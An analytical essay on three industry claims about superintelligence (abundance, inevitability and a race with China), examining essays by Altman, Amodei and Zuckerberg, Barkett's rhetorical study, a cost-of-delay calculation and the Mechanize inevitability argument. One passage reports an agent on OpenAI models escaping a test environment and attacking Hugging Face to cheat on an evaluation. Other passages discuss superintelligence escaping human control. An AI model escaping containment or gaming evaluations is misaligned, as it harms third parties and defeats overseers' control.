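# How the AI industry presents superintelligence as inevitable, abundant and a race with China

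## The three claims and the choice they bear on

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Several AI developers have made it their goal. In essays, lobbying papers and advertising, they and allied writers repeatedly make three claims about it. The abundance claim is that superintelligence will bring so much wealth, health and knowledge that people would lose a great deal by delaying it. The inevitability claim is that someone will build it whatever the public or governments decide. The China-race claim is that the United States must build the most advanced AI first because otherwise China will. Societies could in principle still choose whether to let anyone build superintelligence, and on what conditions, and all three claims bear on that choice.

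### Superintelligence, AGI and the state of AI in late 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, a lower bar than superintelligence. Some experts expect the step from AGI to superintelligence to be short. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what researchers and company leaders have said, gives the usual reason: once AI systems can do most or all of the work of AI research, a shortage of skilled people no longer holds that research back.

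The threshold for superintelligence is less settled than confident use of the word suggests. The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has used two thresholds in the same campaign. Its press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, refers to AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks". The preamble to the campaign's public statement, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, sets the threshold at outperforming all humans by a significant margin on "essentially all cognitive tasks". The difference would matter far more in a law than in an essay, since a system might pass the first threshold well before the second.

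In the United States, "super intelligence" has also had a different, official meaning since the end of September 2026. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) describes an executive order that rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence" across federal agencies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI firms signed a voluntary White House accord under the same name, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Under the order's usage, an agency's customer-service chatbot would count as Super Intelligence whether or not it could outthink people.

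Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI is now "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain". Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI had grown better at building the next generation of AI, a process known in the field as recursive self-improvement. Developers have not always kept control of their systems. In July 2026 an agent running on two models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke out of a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, in order to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI was still able to shut the models down, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*.

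OpenAI names superintelligence as its goal. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that OpenAI is "a superintelligence research company" before anything else. Amadori and colleagues list other companies with the same goal: Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that promises a single product; Meta, which set up a laboratory for the purpose; and the Chinese company Alibaba, although the news report they cite for Alibaba mentions only AGI. Amodei, of Anthropic, prefers the phrase "powerful AI", but his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes a world with "billions of intelligences that are much smarter than humans at everything", which is superintelligence by any of the definitions above.

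### The claims at their strongest

Altman wrote in June 2025 that intelligence and energy "are going to become wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He argues that these two things have long limited human progress, and that a society with plenty of both and good governance could have almost anything else. He expects progress to compound. AI that does AI research might fit a decade of work into a year or even a month, and robots that build more robots and data centres would push the cost of intelligence down towards the cost of the electricity it runs on. If this is right, delay would leave people poorer and let some die of diseases that AI could have cured. Amodei, who thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, recalls that his father died of an illness for which a cure arrived only a few years later. Altman's condition, which people who repeat the claim tend to leave out,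 is that developers must first solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on what people really want over the long term. With that condition, abundance is a reason to build superintelligence once it is safe, but a much weaker reason to build it quickly.

Amodei's January 2026 essay contains the fullest statement of the inevitability claim by a developer. He writes that the creation of powerful AI "was probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", and he has a technical and a political argument for this. The technical argument is that the recipe is very simple, little more than the right data and enough computing power, so many groups can find it. The political argument is that if one company holds back, others will get there nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies holds back, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries will carry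 on and nobody can make them stop, given AI's economic and military value. Amodei therefore calls stopping, or even slowing substantially, "fundamentally untenable".

The political argument is the stronger of the two, but it depends on the lack of an enforcement mechanism, which could change. Amodei also concedes in the same essay that democracies can slow autocracies down by a few years if they deny them chips and the equipment to make chips. So a few governments control an ingredient of the simple recipe and can use that control to delay a determined state. Amodei thinks this leaves room for only "a slight moderation" in the pace. How much room there is seems to be an empirical question that the example of the transistor doesn't settle.

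Amodei also made the China-race claim in a 2025 essay on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, where he wrote that AI companies in democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail". The reasoning behind this claim is what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine. If AI takes over AI research, the leader improves faster than the followers, and a small lead grows instead of shrinking as one would normally expect. The leader turns its advantage into weapons, cyberattacks and missile defences that no rival can match, perhaps good enough to undo nuclear deterrence, and can then stop every other AI programme by threat or by force. On these assumptions, coming second is close to losing a war, and a democracy has good reason to fear a one-party state coming first.

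The assumptions are contestable, however. The doctrine requires that whoever builds superintelligence can control it. Amadori and colleagues identify this as the point on which the doctrine's supporters disagree with those who expect superintelligence to escape control. If the second group is right, whoever builds it first loses along with everybody else. Another group of experts expects AI to replace a great deal of human labour without giving any country a decisive military advantage, so they see a competition with China but no point at which one side wins it.

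### How the claims work together

In November 2026 Amodei brought the three together in one sentence. Stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", he wrote, because authoritarian states must not be the first to build AI, because the benefits are great, and because he believes that safe AI is possible. (He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.)

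The three claims are stronger together partly because each answers a different objection. The industry promises cures and economic growth to people who see no need for superintelligence. It tells those who would give up the cures to avoid the risk that refusing superintelligence will not prevent it. It tells those who would still refuse that doing so would hand superintelligence to China.

The claims also depend on one another, which makes them less secure than three separate arguments would be. Amodei's case that nobody can stop the technology rests largely on authoritarian states pressing ahead, so evidence that China is not racing, or would accept limits, would weaken the inevitability claim as well as the China-race claim. The claims also partly conflict. If superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does, so are its cures, and abundance can only be an argument about timing. The China-race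 claim depends on governments being able to affect who builds superintelligence and when, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they have no influence over whether it gets built in the next decade.

Separating the different kinds of statement removes some of this friction. "The takeoff has started", from Altman's June 2025 essay, is a forecast, or at least a report that a forecast is coming true. Amodei's line about having better models than China is a recommendation. His "fundamentally untenable" is a claim that no alternative exists. Writers easily move from one kind of statement to another, but each kind has to be tested differently.

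A forecast can be tested only if some event could count against it. In July 2026 Altman told the Relentless podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that AI would have to set its own goals and sustain itself, and that the models in the Hugging Face incident had done neither. But Altman expects the change to arrive gradually while daily life still looks normal, so, as Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, any new capability can be taken as another sign of it. Altman also runs one of the companies building the technology, so his forecast is partly an announcement of what OpenAI intends to do.

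A recommendation depends on aims as well as facts. Someone could accept everything Amodei believes about Chinese AI and still reject his advice, for instance because they think losing control is a greater danger than coming second. The claim that no alternative exists is the strongest of the three, and in principle the easiest to refute, since one workable alternative is enough. It is also easy to confuse with a pessimistic forecast. Someone may be 90 per cent sure, and quite possibly right, that governments will fail to agree on limits. Agreement is still an option, though, and people sometimes achieve unlikely outcomes by working for them.

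### Framing and foreclosure

Framing means presenting a matter so that some considerations stand out and others go unnoticed. A car dealer does this by talking about the monthly payment and leaving the total price to the paperwork. Foreclosure means dropping an option from the conversation without arguing against it. The dealer does this by asking whether the customer would like to collect the car on Friday or Saturday, which leaves out the option of going home without one. If the dealer had said instead that the customer's old car would fail its next inspection, that would have been an argument against going home without a new car, and the customer could have checked it.

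Framing an issue isn't wrong in itself, since anyone who presents one has to emphasize something. Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that familiar stories about AI shape how people discuss it, including which questions they think to ask and which outcomes seem possible, and that these stories eventually affect how societies design and regulate the technology. Rehak also doubted that current computer architectures could achieve general AI, and maintained that every existing system was confined to a narrow task. Those doubts look much weaker now, but the argument about narratives doesn't depend on them.

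By this standard, Amodei mostly argues in his essays, because he gives reasons why a halt would fail and readers can examine them. A slogan that states the same conclusion without the reasons forecloses the choice. The effect of a claim therefore depends largely on how it reaches people, and whether the three claims deprive the public of a choice in practice is disputed.

### What refusal would mean

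The best-known proposal to refuse superintelligence, at least for now, is the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that should last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in".

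The signatories were unusually varied. Fortune (2025) listed the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the businessmen Richard Branson and Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Meghan, and, from opposite ends of US politics and security policy, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Hardin adds Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope on AI. More than 1,000 other people had signed at the launch, and the AI Safety Newsletter later put the total at over 50,000. The list shows that the worry crosses the usual political lines, but it is little evidence of whether a prohibition would work, a subject on which most of the signatories have no particular expertise.

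Even the signatories describe their demand differently. One wrote in Asia Times that it was an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the Institute's 2023 request that laboratories pause training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Russell, in a comment that Hardin reproduces, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The text supports both readings because it sets no end date. The prohibition could last for ever if researchers never learn to control superintelligence, or end fairly soon if they do and the public is persuaded.

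The Institute wants developers to go on building controllable AI tools for medicine, energy and education, and several signatories say that such tools could deliver the benefits people care about. This directly challenges the abundance claim. Refusing superintelligence would be a modest loss if specialised tools can find most of the cures, but it may be an enormous one if only a general system far beyond human ability can find them.

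The Statement doesn't say who would declare a scientific consensus, how anyone would measure buy-in, or at what point a developer would have to stop. Some of its sympathisers have tried to fill in the details. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the treaty would treat any AI development that breaks its limits without authorisation as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says about its purpose. This makes the rule workable on paper, but it would also catch some projects that would never have come near the threshold. The rule also depends on states submitting to an international body that grants the authorisations, which Amodei doubts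 they would do.

### Who is speaking

Altman and Amodei both run companies that stand to gain if the public accepts these claims, and Amodei himself puts the money at stake in AI at "literally trillions of dollars per year". That is a good reason to check what they say, since people with a stake tend to notice the evidence that suits them, but it doesn't show whether they are right. Whether the Chinese government would keep going if American companies stopped, for example, doesn't depend on who makes the claim. A warning also isn't credible just because it seems to go against the speaker's interest. Critics have accused Anthropic of hype for its talk of danger, arguing that a dangerous product sounds like a powerful one.

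The Future of Life Institute also has a cause to advance, and in February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. When it published the Statement, its president, Max Tegmark, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The closest figure in Hardin's account of the accompanying poll is the 5 per cent who supported unregulated development. Someone could oppose unregulated development and still want American companies to race under strict rules.

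## The promise of abundance in essays by Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg

The fullest statements of the abundance claim are four essays that heads of AI companies published in 2024 and 2025: two by Sam Altman, one by Dario Amodei and one by Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta. All three expect AI to make people far healthier and richer, but they differ a good deal over what people will get and when. Altman and Zuckerberg both changed what they promised in 2026.

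### What the essays promise, and by when

In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), Altman writes that a lamplighter from an earlier century would find today's prosperity unimaginable, and predicts that the prosperity of a hundred years from now would seem just as unimaginable to us. Sooner than that, he expects each person to have a team of virtual experts and every child to have a tutor in any subject, in a passage quoted in Manton's *Sam Altman’s The Intelligence Age* (2024). He writes that superintelligence could arrive "in a few thousand days (!)", although he allows that it may take longer, as TechSpot reported. Two thousand days from the essay's publication would end in March 2030, and four thousand in September 2035.

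*The Gentle Singularity*, from June 2025, is easier to check. Altman thought AI systems capable of novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, and robots able to do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027. He expected abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s, and suggested that by 2035 people might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next. The forecast for 2026 was right, as AI systems now make original discoveries. In a December interview, Altman discussed how swarms of ten thousand AI agents tackle mathematical proofs that people cannot manage, according to a Chinese version by the news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026).

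Amodei's timeline in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, starts later than Altman's. His promises cover the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", which he defines as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. In 2024 he thought this could come as early as 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026 he thought it might be one to two years away. On that schedule, the promised cures would arrive between about 2032 and 2038.

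Amodei expects medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, prevent Alzheimer's and cure most mental illness. He thinks cancer deaths and new cases could fall by 95 per cent or more, and that the human lifespan could double to 150 years. He bases these predictions on how much he thinks extra intelligence would speed up research. He argues that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology, and that scientists could often have made these discoveries much sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. If a lack of ingenuity is what limits progress, a vast number of virtual biologists might make such discoveries ten times as fast and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. Amodei is very sceptical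 that they could fit 100 years into one, because cells take time to grow and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

The CRISPR example supports this only partly. A good idea did lie unused for decades, but we can't learn from the successes how many equally promising ideas failed in the laboratory, and separating the ideas that work from those that don't is slow even for geniuses.

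Amodei is less confident about poverty. His "dream scenario" is economic growth of 20 per cent a year in the developing world, which he says would raise sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in five to ten years. He puts the region's starting point at about $2,000 per person. At 20 per cent growth, that would rise to roughly $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's figure is around $13,000, so reaching it would take about a decade, or longer if the population grows.

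*Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg's short letter for Meta of July 2025, puts less weight on abundance than on each person having a superintelligence of their own, which would help them reach their goals, be a better friend and "grow to become the person you aspire to be". The letter lists no cures. Its only statements about timing are that superintelligence is "now in sight" and that the rest of the decade will probably decide whether it empowers people or replaces them. Fortune (2025) remarked that one might hope for a vision that went beyond personal empowerment to the good of society.

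Zuckerberg's much longer essay of August 2026, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, goes some way towards that. He writes that people will be able to use superintelligence "in the next few years", that Meta will offer free versions to billions of them, and that there will be more jobs over time. Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, began funding biology to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases this century, and he now expects this "much sooner". He also argues that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, since people's values conflict, so safety depends on giving everybody their own. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they ought to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. This argument works for contests in which equal strength cancels out. It's less reassuring about engineered diseases,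 where one attacker may be able to do more harm than many defenders can undo.

In August 2026 Altman said that he had underestimated the inertia of people and the economy, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026). After GPT-4 came out in 2023, he had expected AI to reshuffle the software industry quickly. Three years later, companies still bought software and organised work much as before, and he was still copying and pasting text between emails instead of asking an AI to do it.

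In a podcast released on 6 December, Altman combined the largest promises yet with a call for limits. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he spoke of nanobots, a space elevator and a cure for the common cold. He also said that governments would need to cap how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and that his confidence that nothing would go wrong if developers started full recursive self-improvement was "not super-high". 凤凰网 reports that he also criticised the promise of abundance itself. Altman said the industry has implicitly offered people material plenty in exchange for their freedom and their say over the future, which he said sounds like an invitation to become a happy pet. He called this both the wrong direction for the technology and a failure of communication. Zuckerberg had made much the same complaint in July 2025, when he accused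 others in the industry of wanting humanity to live "on a dole".

### Barkett's study of the 2024 essays

The most detailed study of how these promises persuade is *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), by Emilio Barkett of Columbia University. It compares *The Intelligence Age* with *Machines of Loving Grace* through a close reading of what each text includes and omits, and how its wording relates to the position of the company behind it. The title refers to the term "sociotechnical imaginaries", from the scholars Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who define them as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people think science and technology can bring about. One example is Atoms for Peace, the American programme that promoted nuclear power. Such a vision contains a view of how people ought to live, and once it is established,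 people stop noticing that other futures were possible.

Scholars developed the idea mainly to study governments. Barkett applies it to companies because the few firms with the skill and money to build advanced AI now largely define what the technology means, and voters can't remove them. He finds four rhetorical operations in both essays.

Barkett uses "self-exemption" to mean disowning the role of prophet and then playing it. His example from Amodei is a good one. Amodei opens by saying he usually avoids talking about the benefits of AI because he doesn't want to sound like a propagandist and dislikes AI leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He then predicts the defeat of most diseases and a doubled lifespan. Barkett's example from Altman is much weaker. It is a single sentence in which Altman concedes that the Intelligence Age "will not be an entirely positive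 story", but says the upside is so tremendous that people must work out how to handle the risks. Altman doesn't disown anything there. He admits a risk and moves on, which Barkett elsewhere calls qualified acknowledgment, so self-exemption appears in only one of the two texts.

Teleological naturalization means presenting a technology as the next stage of history, although particular companies and investors decided to build it. Altman traces history from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to a path "paved with compute, energy, and human will", and sums up decades of disputed research as "deep learning worked". Barkett cites Amodei's claims that fairness and cooperation eventually lead to democracy and the rule of law, that "this is where humanity was already headed", and that AI can get us there sooner. He also cites "eternal 1991", Amodei's term for a world in which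 democracies keep the upper hand permanently.

Here Barkett overstates his case. Amodei writes that the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely", and he sees no strong reason to think AI will inherently favour democracy. He says an "eternal 1991" might follow if a coalition of democracies does several difficult things well. Barkett could have found better support near the start of the essay, where Amodei says that the development of AI and many of its benefits seem inevitable "unless the risks derail everything".

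Qualified acknowledgment means admitting a risk and then carrying on as if it didn't matter. Altman grants that jobs will change, then says that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. Amodei names five things that limit what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the physical world, missing data, the complexity of some problems, human institutions and the laws of physics. Barkett thinks that these limits mainly make guesses, such as a tenfold speed-up, look calculated. No model produces the tenfold figure, but the limits do pass a test that Barkett himself suggests for telling real caution from display, which is whether an admission narrows the claims that come after it. They are why Amodei rejects a transformation within days, and why he is more cautious about economies than about medicine.

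Implicit indispensability means making a company seem essential to the future without presenting it as a business. Neither essay discusses revenue, investors or competitors. "We" sometimes means humanity and sometimes the company. Because the essays describe no other route to the cures, anyone who objects seems to be keeping medicine from sick people. Barkett says that Anthropic appears only twice in Amodei's essay. It appears at least four times, but never as a company with something to sell, so Barkett's point still holds.

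Barkett considers two simpler explanations. The first is that Amodei's opening is just a careful writer's hedging. Barkett replies that hedging qualifies particular claims, whereas Amodei sets aside a whole class of criticism and then does what the critics complain of. The second is that the essays are signals to investors and regulators. The timing fits, since OpenAI was trying to raise between $6 billion and $6.5 billion when Altman's essay appeared, according to TechSpot. Barkett accepts this reading but thinks the essays also help create the role of steward of humanity's future, which their authors then occupy. This matters for policy because disclosure rules might be enough to correct a sales pitch but would do little about an authority that people have come to take for granted.

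That may be right, but the texts don't provide enough evidence to decide, because a chief executive who wanted only to reassure investors might have written the same sentences. Barkett argues against this simpler explanation on the grounds that competitors have a reason to sound different, yet these two sound alike. He concedes that companies in a young industry can also gain by telling the same story. Two essays are too few to show whether the similarity comes from the companies' position or from imitation.

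Barkett acknowledges a larger gap, which is that he has no evidence about how readers respond. He describes what the essays attempt and leaves their success to other research. The published reactions to Altman's next essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, suggest that some readers resist. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) reports that nearly 600,000 people read the essay, and compares Altman's statements to a teenager's first science fiction novel. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanks Altman for publishing it but objects that it tries to persuade people that everything will be fine when the default is that it won't be. Even a sympathetic newsletter, Faster, Please!, warns in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* that Altman is hardly disinterested. These are professional commentators, and other readers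 may have reacted quite differently. OpenAI itself uses the phrase "Intelligence Age", which has been the name of a series on its news site since August 2026, according to its *Intelligence Age* page.

### How far the pattern fits the 2025 essays

Barkett suggests testing his four operations on other companies, including Meta. The two 2025 essays allow a small test, and the results are mixed.

*The Gentle Singularity* naturalizes technological progress. Altman writes that "we are climbing the long arc of exponential technological progress", as though the slope were already there and people only had to walk up it. He acknowledges that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but qualifies this by saying that the world will be getting richer so quickly that new policies become possible. In place of the lamplighter from his earlier essay, he uses a subsistence farmer who would look at our jobs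 and call them fake. He gives the alignment risk real weight, however, because his plan depends on solving alignment first.

Altman barely uses self-exemption. He admits that some of his predictions may sound crazy, but he never distances himself from prophets. Implicit indispensability is absent, because he names OpenAI and its goal openly. Where "we" could have shifted from meaning humanity to meaning the company, he explains that he means "the whole industry, not just OpenAI".

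Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* fits Barkett's account even less well. Zuckerberg presents superintelligence as the continuation of a trend that began when 90 per cent of people were farmers. But he says that what people will direct it towards is "an open question", so he uses history only to argue that it will arrive. He gives safety two sentences, followed by "Still, we believe", which is a very clear case of qualified acknowledgment. The essay contains no self-exemption. Altman and Amodei keep their companies in the background, whereas Zuckerberg writes that Meta has the resources, expertise and will to build superintelligence, mentions its products, and attacks its rivals' plans.

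Barkett expected some of this, since he limits his claim to companies that share the position of OpenAI and Anthropic, including a strong public emphasis on safety. The claim that the essays are silent about money holds up better than the claim that they are silent about the company. Zuckerberg's 2026 essay runs to about 6,500 words and never mentions advertising, as the marketing trade site PPC Land pointed out. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, and a personal agent that knows everything its owner cares about would be worth a great deal to advertisers. In the blog post *The Future is for Everyone*, Daly calls the essay "a shareholder letter dressed up as a humanitarian manifesto", because a superintelligence for every person on Earth is a market large enough to justify any amount of spending. This is a reason to ask who pays for the free version, but it has no bearing on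 whether AI will cure diseases.

### What a year's delay would cost

A rough sum puts a figure on the cost of delay. Suppose that superintelligence, once it was working well, would prevent 20 million deaths a year, about a third of all deaths worldwide. A delay of one year would then cost 20 million lives. Suppose also that there is some chance of superintelligence killing everyone, and that people could use the extra year to reduce it. There are about 8.2 billion people, so the delay breaks even when

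20 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.0024,

that is, when it cuts the risk by about 0.24 percentage points.

This is a small reduction for anyone who takes the risk seriously. If the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent, a year of safety work has to remove only about a twentieth of it. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a thousand should not wait at all, because even removing all of it would not justify a year's delay. Each further year of delay has to reduce the risk by another 0.24 percentage points, so a 5 per cent risk could never justify waiting more than about 20 years.

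The case for speed is stronger if superintelligence could stop people dying of old age. Amodei thinks it possible, though far from certain, that most people now alive could then live as long as they want. If AI prevented all of the roughly 60 million deaths a year, the break-even point would rise to about 0.7 percentage points, but it would vary greatly from person to person. An 80-year-old in a rich country has roughly a one in twenty chance of dying within a year, so on purely selfish grounds they might accept a few extra percentage points of risk to get the cure in time. A healthy 20-year-old, whose chance of dying this year is around one in a thousand or less, has strong reason to wait. People who urge speed on behalf of the sick have a valid point that critics of the industry tend to overlook.

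The calculation counts only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, while nearly all of them would still be born after a year's delay. Philosophers disagree about whether it is a loss if people never exist. If it is, the break-even point is much lower, because the number of possible future people is enormous.

It also assumes that waiting makes things safer, which depends on what people do with the time. If one country stops and another carries on, the delay may achieve nothing. Zuckerberg argues this way in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, where he warns that slowing American releases "even by a month" could endanger American leadership. He doesn't base that warning on the patients who would die in the meantime, and he allows that taking more time may be safer when the American lead is longer than a few months. His objection to delay therefore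 belongs mostly to the China-race claim.

Extra time to prepare would probably be useful, since a year matters more when technology advances very quickly. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, written by researchers outside the AI companies, agrees with Amodei that AI able to replace human researchers would compress a century of technological progress into a decade. It also predicts that this would create a wide range of serious challenges. If the whole twentieth century had happened between 1900 and 1910, governments would have faced nuclear weapons within a few years of the first aeroplane.

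Delaying AI by a year may also delay its benefits by less than a year, because of the inertia Altman acknowledges. If hospitals, regulators and clinical trials hold up treatments, some of the wait would happen anyway, and they could catch up during a pause in AI development. Amodei argues that very effective medicines get through quickly, as the mRNA vaccines for COVID did in nine months. But that was during a worldwide emergency, and he acknowledges that a drug that slows ageing would need far longer trials.

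The total, like any average over 8.2 billion people, also doesn't show who gains and who bears the risk. Amodei guesses that, with a huge effort, perhaps half of the health benefits from AI would reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. A farmer in Malawi would therefore be less likely than a shareholder in California to get the medicine in time, while facing the same risk of extinction. Most people, including the farmer, had no part in setting these terms.

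The most damaging omission is that saving the 20 million lives may not require superintelligence. The sum should include only the deaths that superintelligence would prevent and narrower AI would not. If narrower systems could prevent three-quarters of them, the number of lives lost to the delay falls to 5 million and the break-even point to 0.06 points. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which favours such systems, made this argument in reply to Zuckerberg, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Zuckerberg's own evidence fits that view rather well, since he supports his prediction about disease by citing existing specialised models of cells and proteins.

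Amodei gives the best reason to doubt that narrow AI could deliver this abundance. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize, yet he calls it a narrow tool in a narrow domain. He argues that the large gains will come from AI that does everything a biologist does, including inventing methods and running experiments, which requires a general system. But his argument about limits is also a reason not to go much further. If cells, trials and missing data already limit what a million virtual Nobel laureates can do, making each of them much cleverer would speed up cures by less and less, while the danger of losing control would probably grow. Altman now seems willing to accept a limit. The cap on intelligence he proposed in December 2026 makes sense only if he thinks that AI that people can still understand would deliver enough of the abundance to be worth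 having.

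## "The future of AI is already written" and the case for inevitability

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that in the long run people cannot impose a cap on machine intelligence, such as the one Altman proposed in December 2026. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that builds simulated workplaces and sells them to AI developers, who use them to train AI agents on tasks such as software engineering. Its aim is "the full automation of the economy", as quoted in *Technocalvinism*, Drago's reply to the essay. The essay ends with a job advertisement: "Want to help accelerate the inevitable? We're hiring software engineers."

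Mechanize earns its money by speeding up what its founders call unavoidable. But the founders also give reasons for their view and address counterexamples, while most people who call advanced AI inevitable simply assert it.

The conclusion of "The future of AI is already written" concerns AI that can replace human workers in every job, which is closer to AGI than to superintelligence. A society could in principle automate all its work with such AI without going on to build superintelligence. The argument extends to superintelligence only if the step from AGI is as short as some experts expect and nobody stops developers from taking it.

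### The argument

Barnett and colleagues hold a strong form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and societies can only adapt. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which people can obstruct with barriers but can't keep from reaching the bottom. They reject the idea that humanity chooses its course like a ship's captain.

"The future of AI is already written" starts with the order in which inventions appear. Nobody could make a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses, or electric light before someone could generate electricity. It argues that inventions therefore form a tree of dependencies that people discover rather than design.

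Barnett and colleagues then argue that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. The sociologist Robert K. Merton thought such multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science. Barnett and colleagues also cite GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. They estimate that enough computing power for it had become available about two years earlier.

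Barnett and colleagues also draw evidence from civilisations that had never met. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, money, tax officials and a standing army, although their society had developed separately from his for over 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient solution to a problem.

The obvious objection is that people have held some technologies back, and the essay's answer matters most for superintelligence. Barnett and colleagues say that restraint is easy when a good substitute exists. A country that gives up nuclear power can burn coal or gas. Nuclear weapons have no good substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread. Catholic monarchies failed to control the printing press, Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery from foreigners, and the United States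 gave up trying to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. They concede that human cloning looks like a real exception, but a country that cloned people would wait decades for any advantage, and cloning has been feasible for only about a generation. They conclude that attempts to prevent a technology fail if it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.

Barnett and colleagues think AI fits this rule better than anything else, since machines can in principle do any task. They expect tools that merely help workers to disappear. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean one room at a time, whereas a manufacturer can build a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They also predict that firms and countries that insist on human workers will fall behind those that don't. Finally, they argue that people should speed up full automation because it would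 be so good for them.

### Eventually, soon and now

"Inevitable" can mean that someone will build a technology eventually, that someone will build it soon, or that the companies now building it have no sensible choice but to continue. *On Inevitability* (Borretti, 2026), a blog post that argues against the whole idea, proposes attaching a number of years to the word. Calling superintelligence "10-inevitable" means that someone is certain to build it within ten years, a forecast that can turn out wrong. Without a number, the word covers the entire future of humanity, in which almost anything will happen. Borretti compares building superintelligence today because someone will build it eventually to thinking "I'm going to die someday, so why not today?"

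Most of the Mechanize evidence supports only the claim that inventions arrive eventually. The dependency tree puts inventions in order but doesn't date them. Civilisations that developed separately do suggest that useful ideas will turn up somewhere, but also that they can take a very long time. People in Mesopotamia were writing more than two thousand years before anyone in Mexico was. Mesoamerican craftsmen put wheels on toys, yet nobody there seems to have built a cart, presumably because they had no animals to pull one. If the timing of superintelligence were that loose, governments would have plenty of time to decide what to do about it.

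The inventors in the essay often finished within months of one another, so independent invention seems to be better evidence for "soon". Hall and Héroult's case is good evidence that the world would have had their aluminium process without Hall. But both men wanted cheap aluminium and no government was trying to stop them, so the case is hardly any evidence about a world that had decided against aluminium. Similarly, one AI company that withdraws on its own may change little, but it doesn't follow that a law binding all of them would also change little.

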